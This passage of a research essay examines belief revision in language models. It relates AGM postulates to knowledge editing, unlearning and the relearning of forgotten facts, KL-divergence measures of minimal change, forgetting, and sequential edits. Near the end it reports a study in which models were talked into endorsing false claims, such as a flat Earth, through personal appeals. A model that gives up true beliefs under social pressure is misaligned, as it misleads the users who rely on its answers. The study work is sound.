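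Deleting the largest parts removes every edit in the matrix, including any that a developer wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reverse only chosen edits. They train a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the leading vectors uᵢ and vᵢ to shrink the entries that matter for the chosen facts. They made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and reversed 50. On those 50, agreement with the original model rose from 21 to 96 percent. On the other 50, the model still agreed with the edited model 74 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent after deleting whole parts. The method did worse on Llama 3 with MEMIT, where agreement was 59 percent with the original model on the reversed edits and 55 percent with the edited model on the others.

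This is good evidence that a moderate number of edits occupy partly separate places in a matrix, so a developer can withdraw one without withdrawing them all. It is weaker evidence that the old belief survived. Jiang and colleagues train the numbers toward a target answer for each fact, which they take from a copy of the model with the largest parts deleted. The training could therefore be writing "Paris" back in as well as uncovering it.

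### Edits that fade during unrelated training

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and later training, mostly on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. The edits usually weakened, but by very different amounts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the edits' success rate on ZsRE from 93.2 to 50.5 percent. Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-J after 1,000 MEMIT edits lowered it only from 99.1 to 98.7 percent.

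A failed edit can mean that the old answer has returned or only that the new one has weakened. The ZsRE score doesn't distinguish between the two, because it measures only whether the model produces the new answer.

Cheng and colleagues show that fine-tuning an edited model can bring back its original answer or produce a third one. One edit changed a television programme's country of origin from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model said "India" again. Another changed an engraver's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said "London". They report that models often give a common word of the same type instead of the original answer, but they don't count how often.

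The CounterFact results give a rough measure of the balance between the old and new answers, because the score compares the two directly. For a set of 100 facts, the unedited Llama 2 preferred the new answer 20 percent of the time. AlphaEdit raised this to 96 percent, and fine-tuning only the edited layers then lowered it to 66 percent. If that fine-tuning had restored the model's original preferences, the figure would have fallen to about 20 percent. Fine-tuning every layer instead gave 98 percent, perhaps because each layer changed less.

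The activations also suggest interference more than reversal. Fine-tuning shifted them further than editing had, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's. A return to the old belief should have moved them back along the same line. As in the tests with prefixes, showing that edits are unusually fragile would require comparing them with beliefs from pre-training that the model held equally confidently.

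### Reteaching some of the forgotten facts

A common test of unlearning is to fine-tune the model on the forgotten material and see how much returns. *BLADE* (2026) does this with the whole set of forgotten texts, and the unlearning weakens for both its own method and a rival. This test can't distinguish what the model had kept from what it has just relearned unless we also know how quickly a model learns the same facts for the first time.

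Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by reteaching some facts and testing others. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They trained Llama 3 8B to unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths and tested it on the remaining fifth. They count a fact as removed only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

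For facts from pre-training, the unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught questions returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods. One of them fine-tunes the model on sentences that state wrong answers, which closely resembles training a model to say "Rome". This method had lowered accuracy less than the other two, so there was also less to recover.

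To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly had some. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35 percent after unlearning and rose to 83 percent after they retrained the model on other birthdays.

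When a model learned invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and was then made to forget them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35 percent. Facts learned in a short burst of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training, though this is only one dataset. The result is still a reason to distrust results from benchmarks such as TOFU, where models also learn the facts by fine-tuning.

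Later methods do better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The table gives accuracy on the event years, in percent, and the unlearned model's general knowledge scores. RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text towards a random vector. The methods in the other two rows add techniques that keep unlearning away from widely shared directions.

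| Model | After unlearning | After reteaching other years | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 68.4 (no unlearning or reteaching) | 65.1 |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU with both techniques | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| A method that disrupts feed-forward outputs, with both techniques | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

Their explanation is that unlearning mostly changes the directions in which activations vary most. Many facts share these directions, so reteaching some facts repairs them for all. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that reteaching undoes along a direction with variance s² after T steps is:

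1 − exp(−c s² T)

Here c is a constant. If cT = 0.3, reteaching undoes 93 percent of the change in a direction with variance 9, but only 3 percent in a direction with variance 0.1. With a hundred times as many steps, the formula gives 95 percent for the low-variance direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the retraining signal along low-variance directions averages out, so the change would last. But a fact that resists a fixed amount of retraining may still be in the model, only better hidden. Deeb and Roger make a similar point about their own test, which could miss facts hidden in separate places in the model.

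Whether forgotten knowledge returns can depend heavily on how the model is retrained. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model retaught two of five forgotten topics answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three after 1,000 steps. In another retraining set-up, the paper's measure of remaining knowledge rose to 58 percent.

Retraining a model can bring back forgotten answers even when the new material is about a different subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions asking for the names of different authors. The questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names, because they had the same form as the test questions. In another experiment, with Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored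 about as much of the old answers as text about the books did.

By analogy, after a model has forgotten which city the Eiffel Tower is in, training it on "Where is the Colosseum? In Rome" may bring back "Paris" more effectively than training it on the tower's height. The Colosseum's location is no evidence about the tower's, so this kind of training seems to lift a block on a type of answer. Yoon and colleagues reduced the effect by rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, much as varied documents helped SDF implant a belief more widely.

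### What recovery requires

AGM's recovery postulate requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores any other beliefs lost in the removal. Suppose a developer removes only p, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and the model also stops saying that the tower is in France. If reteaching p brings back "France", the model has behaved as recovery requires. An agent that doesn't satisfy recovery would also say "France", provided it still knew that Paris is in France. The return of "France" therefore doesn't show that the model had kept p after the removal.

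In the relearning experiments, the facts that returned were themselves targets for removal, and they don't follow from the facts that were retaught. Let c be "The Colosseum is in Rome", and suppose the developer wants to remove both p and c. The original beliefs allow only the possibility in which both are true. The table shows three ways for an agent to end up believing neither.

| Possibilities allowed after the removal | Strongest belief that remains | After reteaching p |
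|---|---|---|
| Both true, or both false | p ↔ c | c returns |
| Both true, or exactly one true | p ∨ c | No opinion about c |
| All four combinations | None about p or c | No opinion about c |

All three agents satisfy success for both p and c, so questions asked right after the removal wouldn't distinguish them. Only the agent that kept p ↔ c gets c back when it learns p. "If the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the Colosseum is in Rome" describes quite well a model in which retraining on one landmark restores another, though it is a strange claim about buildings to retain.

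AGM can require this outcome. If we represent the removal as a single contraction by p ∨ c, recovery preserves the conditional (p ∨ c) → c, as it did in the Cleopatra case, so learning p brings back c. An agent could therefore satisfy every AGM postulate and fail Deeb and Roger's test. An agent with the belief base {p, c} would pass, because its base never contained that conditional.

The return of c shows incomplete removal only if the model couldn't have got the answer another way. In a multiple-choice test with four cities, a model that has lost c will still guess correctly about a quarter of the time, and learning "Paris" might teach it that the right answers tend to be capitals. The experiment therefore needs a control model that never learned p or c, is taught p in the same way, and is then tested on c with the same question.

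Suppose that, over many such pairs, the original model scores 68 percent after the lesson, the unlearned model 60 and the control 31. The surviving share of the knowledge is then (60 − 31) / (68 − 31), or about 78 percent. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 60 / 68, or 88 percent, because it doesn't subtract what a model can score without the knowledge. Their rate would be 31 / 68, or 46 percent, even if the knowledge had been completely removed.

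They ran this control for the invented birthdays, where a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2 percent. If the original model scored close to 100 percent, a recovery rate below 35 percent would be close to what complete removal would produce. For facts from pre-training, the control would require training a new model from scratch without them. An easier substitute would be questions of the same form about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which it can't have learned.

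A control also helps when unlearning has damaged the whole model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found that methods with similar forgetting scores can change a model in very different ways. They class some methods as globally destructive because they affect general text about as much as the target. Retraining could restore such a model's general ability to answer questions, which might raise its score to the control's level without any forgotten fact returning. Any part of the score above that level would still have to come from the weights.

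The same design could test whether fine-tuning replaces old beliefs. A developer could train a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the Colosseum in Madrid, then correct only the claim about the tower. Darwiche and Pearl's postulate would explain why the model's old beliefs about the tower return, but it would not explain the result if the model also went back to placing the Colosseum in Rome. An agent might reasonably doubt everything it had learned alongside the false claim, but it could go back to the right city only if it had kept the old answer.

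### Whether deletion should satisfy recovery

In Hansson's Cleopatra example, details return without warrant, and this is the failure that matters most to a developer deleting private information. Suppose a model has learned a woman's address and telephone number from a leaked file, and the developer deletes both. If a user who already knows the address can teach it to the model and get the number back, the deletion has failed, even though it may satisfy the recovery postulate. The model has kept the conditional "If she lives there, this is her number", which is itself private information.

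Non-recovery alone is too weak a standard, because a model that forgot everything would meet it. It is also too strict if it means that relearning one fact should bring back nothing else. A model that relearns where the Eiffel Tower is should be able to use facts it was never meant to lose to work out which country the tower is in and how to get there from the Louvre. For deletion, a belief base gives a better standard than either recovery or a rule that nothing else may return. Under this standard, a model that is retaught a fact should regain only what follows from that fact together with the knowledge it was meant to keep.

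Makinson defended recovery by arguing that a belief set doesn't record the agent's reasons. Developers, however, often know which texts they want to delete, and a model retrained without those texts would show which beliefs can legitimately return. If the telephone number also appears in a public directory that stays in the training data, its return after unlearning wouldn't show that the model had retained anything from the leaked file.

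Recovery is more attractive to a developer who withdraws a belief only while checking it. If the check confirms that the tower is in Paris, the developer will want the model to regain its former beliefs about the tower without having to teach it each one again.

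## How much else changes: minimal change in weights, outputs and beliefs

Under AGM's principle of minimal change, an agent gives up no more beliefs than it has to. Developers also try to keep the side effects of training small, but they usually limit how far the weights move or how much the output probabilities change, rather than how many beliefs change. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

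### Three measures of a small change

The simplest measure is distance in weights, such as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual measure for outputs is KL divergence. If P(y) is the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and Q(y) is the trained model's probability, then for one prompt:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is large if training has made a previously likely answer very unlikely. In the earlier illustration, ten training steps lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.05, raised "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.92 and lowered all other answers combined from 0.08 to 0.03. The divergence is 2.60, but swapping P and Q gives 3.35. Researchers average the divergence over many prompts, so the result also depends on which prompts they choose.

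Suppose a model receives 1,000 equally common prompts, and five of the answers depend on where the Eiffel Tower is: its city, its country, the nearest airport, the language on nearby signs and the walk from the Louvre. Suppose also that each changed answer contributes a divergence of 2.60.

| Change to the model | Distance in weights | Average divergence | Resulting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections | Large | 0 | The same as before |
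| "Rome" for the direct question only | Can be very small | 0.0026 | Inconsistent |
| "Rome" and its four consequences | Probably larger | 0.0130 | Consistent |

After the second change, the model places the tower in Rome, Rome in Italy and the tower in France. Under AGM, a revision must be consistent before we consider whether it is minimal, so this edit fails. It would look perfect if we counted only the beliefs that the model gave up, because the model may not have given up any. The smallest acceptable revision here changes all five answers, so it has five times the divergence of the faulty one.

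### What locality scores reward

A locality score is a fair test if its questions are about the Louvre, but some researchers expect every other fact to stay the same. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) use "ripple effect" for any side effect of an edit on a model's memory of other facts. They write that editing methods aim to eliminate it completely. Cohen and colleagues use the same term for changes that an edit should cause.

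Wang and colleagues test the facts that the model represents most similarly to the edited one, because edits affect these most. Their method, SIR, then retrains the model on the facts that changed most. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome and the model correctly inferred that the tower was no longer in France, "The Eiffel Tower is in France" would probably be among those facts. The evaluation would count that inference as damage, and SIR would train the model to output "France" again.

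Much of the change they measure is damage. They report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.5 percent of unrelated facts. But one score for all other facts can't separate damage from correct inference. If we ask 100 questions after an edit and ten of the answers ought to change, the score doesn't distinguish those ten changes from damage.

| Edited model | All answers unchanged | Correct changes | Answers correctly kept |
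|---|---|---|---|
| Draws no consequences | 100% | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
| Draws every consequence | 90% | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
| Changes ten unrelated answers | 90% | 0 of 10 | 80 of 90 |

The first column ranks the model that ignored every consequence highest, and gives the correct model the same score as the damaged one.

An experimenter can separate the two kinds of fact by sorting the questions before training, using the same standard as in the closure test. The answer "France" conflicts with "Rome" in every plausible scenario, so it ought to change. An answer ought to stay the same if no plausible scenario affects it, as with the tower being made of iron. Other answers depend on the scenario, such as whether the tower was built for an exhibition in Paris. For these, the experimenter can check only that the model's answers are consistent with each other. The prompts used to measure KL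 divergence need the same sorting, because a low value is good only on prompts whose answers ought to stay the same.

### Contradictions that damage unrelated facts

Clemente and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) found that training on contradictions can severely damage a model's knowledge of unrelated facts. They used simple statements from CounterFact and three models that are all small by present standards: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They first trained each model on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones that did not conflict with the first set. Afterward, GPT-2 small retained about 93 percent of the original 2,000.

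In the other experiment, they added a third step, training the model on 1,000 statements that contradicted the facts from the second step. Fine-tuning taught the model 99 percent of the contradictions, but its accuracy on the original 2,000 facts fell to 18 percent. They conclude that even 10 to 100 contradictions can destroy up to 80 percent of unrelated knowledge. The larger models showed the same tendency.

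They also tested whether updating only certain neurons would prevent the damage. They used gradients to find "stubborn" neurons, which earlier training had used heavily, and "plastic" ones, which it had hardly used. "Candidate" neurons had the largest gradients for the new facts. When the new facts didn't contradict old ones, updating only plastic neurons kept accuracy on the old facts above 98 percent, although the model needed more of these neurons to learn the new facts. The table shows the results for contradictions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of unrelated facts the model kept, and the second is the percentage of contradictions it learned.

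| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 11 / 100 | 24 / 100 | 18 / 99 |
| 8,000 candidate neurons | 60 / 99 | 54 / 97 | 20 / 100 |
| 8,000 stubborn neurons | 62 / 97 | 53 / 94 | 20 / 100 |
| 8,000 plastic neurons | 91 / 2 | 43 / 6 | 22 / 28 |
| ROME | 89 / 24 | 43 / 30 | 15 / 16 |
| MEMIT | 96 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 61 / 20 |

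With plastic neurons and MEMIT, the model learned almost none of the ten contradictions, which is the only reason these methods seem to protect the old facts. With 1,000 contradictions, no method in the table both taught them and kept most of the unrelated facts.

Full fine-tuning did more damage with ten contradictions than with 1,000, which suggests that part of the harm came from training intensively on a few sentences. Training equally hard on ten new facts that contradict nothing would show how much. The comparison at 1,000 facts, 93 percent versus 18 percent, is better evidence than the ten-contradiction result that contradiction itself matters.

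This damage fits neither removal nor layering. Contraction would keep a fact about a building, because that fact doesn't help to imply anything about an actress's mother tongue. Layering would also leave the unrelated facts alone. The experiment measured only the models' answers. Reteaching some of the lost facts, as Deeb and Roger did after unlearning, would show whether the others were still in the weights.

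Clemente and colleagues propose detecting contradictions before training on them. They trained simple classifiers to sort statements into known, new and contradictory, using the model's activations and gradients. The best of these was right 94.7 percent of the time for a model that had only been pre-trained, and a classifier that used only the output probabilities reached 98.3 percent. This test was fairly easy, because GPT-3.5 had written the new facts about invented people and places, such as a musician called Zara Zorin, so the classifiers could have recognized new facts by their unfamiliar names. When developers find a contradiction, Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping both facts with their context, for instance as "before" and "after", which would make the change an update instead of a revision.

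### Confident predictions and forgetting

Larger models show a milder version of the same problem. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and looked for "confident conflicts", which are tokens in the training text to which the model gives a low probability while confidently predicting a different token. They measured confidence by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has most of the probability. When they skipped tokens in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy, the loss of general abilities nearly disappeared.

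Their explanation is that confident conflicts cause very large gradients. But the gradient with respect to the output scores is only modestly larger. For our model, which gives "Paris" 0.90 and "Rome" 0.02, the gradient for "Rome" has a length of 1.33, compared with 0.99 for an undecided model that gives 50 cities 0.02 each. The bigger difference is in how far the scores have to move. The undecided model ranks "Rome" first after any small step, while the confident one must first close a log-odds gap of 3.8.

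Diao and colleagues' method multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to between 0 and 1. On Qwen3 4B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on general tests by 4.6 points and their method lowered it by 1.0, with almost the same gain in mathematics. But in our example, the method would give "Rome" a weight of only about 0.13. It is poorly suited to correcting a firmly held mistake, because it protects the model mainly by making it learn less from text that contradicts it.

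### Staying close to the original model's outputs

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, which is why researchers call the training on-policy, and the rewarded answers become more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this with fine-tuning on supplied answers by training Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved much more of the model's other abilities.

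They then looked for a measure that would predict forgetting. In a small image classifier, they compared how much of the variation in forgetting each of several measures explained.

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to trained | 96% |
| KL divergence, trained to original | 93% |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 58% |
| Change in activations, L2 distance | 55% |
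| Change in weights, L1 distance | 34% |

They measured the divergence only on the new task, so a developer can compute it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. In the language models, it explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Distance in weights was a much worse predictor, since some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones did.

The advantage of reinforcement learning came from the answers it taught. When the researchers gave the image classifier the correct labels closest to its original outputs, ordinary fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. They also prove, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning finds the fully rewarded solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If A is the set of rewarded answers and every distribution over answers is possible, this solution is:

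Q(y) = P(y) / P(A) for answers in A, and 0 for all others

Suppose the reward accepts any answer except "Paris". The solution then keeps the remaining answers in their original proportions, giving "Rome" 0.02/0.10, or 0.20, and the others a total of 0.80. This is close to AGM's minimal revision by "The tower is not in Paris". But if the reward accepts only "Rome", the solution gives "Rome" a probability of 1, which is also the target of ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could also reward "Rome" only when the model produces it, which happens just 2 percent of the time. The benefits seen in mathematics, where many solutions are acceptable, may therefore be smaller when a developer wants to replace a single fact.

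Researchers disagree about whether KL divergence is the cause of forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the penalty on KL divergence made little difference in most cases, and they attribute the benefit to on-policy data. Fine-tuning on answers the model generated at the start of each pass through the data gave much of the same protection. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found an exception in Qwen 2.5 3B, where the model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence but kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept 72.5 percent of the attention heads that the original model had used for the task, compared with 59.0 percent after fine-tuning. This result comes from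 one small model, and the reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so the two methods were not tested independently.

The results also depend on the source of the training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Gemma than in another Qwen model.

Low divergence on ordinary prompts doesn't show what remains inside a model, and neither does high divergence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model that mixes an old and a new way of answering:

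Q = β P_old + (1 − β) P_new

Training only on new data drives β to zero, so the old answers disappear from the output. But P_old remains unchanged, and raising β would bring all the old answers back.

Developers can teach a model new facts without a reward and still get some of the benefits of on-policy training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a model with a demonstration in its prompt acts as the teacher for the same model without the demonstration. This method taught new knowledge more accurately than fine-tuning and caused less forgetting.

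### Many small edits in succession

Edits that are each close to minimal can add up to a large change. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested medical edits on Llama models. When the models were edited one fact at a time with MEMIT, they scored zero on both general knowledge questions and school mathematics. AlphaEdit preserved most of these abilities after 100 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that models edited with later baseline methods also declined sharply on most general tests after 5,000 edits.

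In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to repeated edits gradually disrupting the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices, on which general abilities depend. Protecting these directions during each edit substantially preserved general abilities over as many as 20,000 edits.

The order of edits also matters. A method that ignores earlier edits can overwrite them, whereas one that computes all the edits together has to satisfy them jointly. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) introduces a procedure that makes edits one at a time but, after each one, produces the same model as computing all the edits so far in one batch. The result therefore doesn't depend on the order in which the facts arrived. This is desirable only if the facts don't contradict one another,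 because a developer who corrects an earlier edit wants the later one to replace it.

These results count against the view that contradictions inevitably destroy unrelated knowledge. Clemente and colleagues themselves note that most knowledge editing contradicts what a model has learned, and recent methods can make thousands of such edits while preserving the model's general abilities. However, preserving general abilities is a weaker achievement than keeping the model's beliefs consistent.

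### Whether models protect central beliefs

When a new belief conflicts with several old ones, an AGM agent gives up the least entrenched. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for something similar in language models. They distinguish certainty, which is how strongly an agent holds a belief, from centrality, which is how much else would have to change if the belief were false. Someone can be certain of a fact that nothing else depends on.

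Researchers tried to persuade models to give up five beliefs: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data, or used the model's earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence against the beliefs. A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement in at least one of five conversations.

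All eight models in the first group, available in October 2025, gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the personal appeals and gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything at all.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these beliefs as core ones under the conditions tested. This is weak evidence about entrenchment in the AGM sense, which ranks beliefs by how readily an agent gives them up. Under enough pressure, an agent can give up any belief except a logical truth and still give up peripheral beliefs first. The study did not test peripheral beliefs for comparison. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and Thorne that did compare the two kinds and found that models sometimes protected central facts but often treated all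 claims as equally open to revision.

Conversations also leave the weights unchanged, so how easily a model yields to an argument may not predict how easily training changes its belief. In Slocum and colleagues' training experiments, the best predictor of success was the probability that the model had given to the false answer beforehand, which measures certainty rather than centrality. An experimenter could test centrality by choosing pairs of facts that a model is equally confident about but that differ in how many other beliefs depend on them, then comparing how much training it takes to reverse each one.

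Another test would check which other beliefs change after an edit. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can become consistent by concluding either that the tower is in Italy or that Rome is in France. Believing that Rome is in France would also require changes to the model's beliefs about the Colosseum, the Vatican and the Italian government. If models protect central beliefs, they should almost always conclude that the tower is in Italy.
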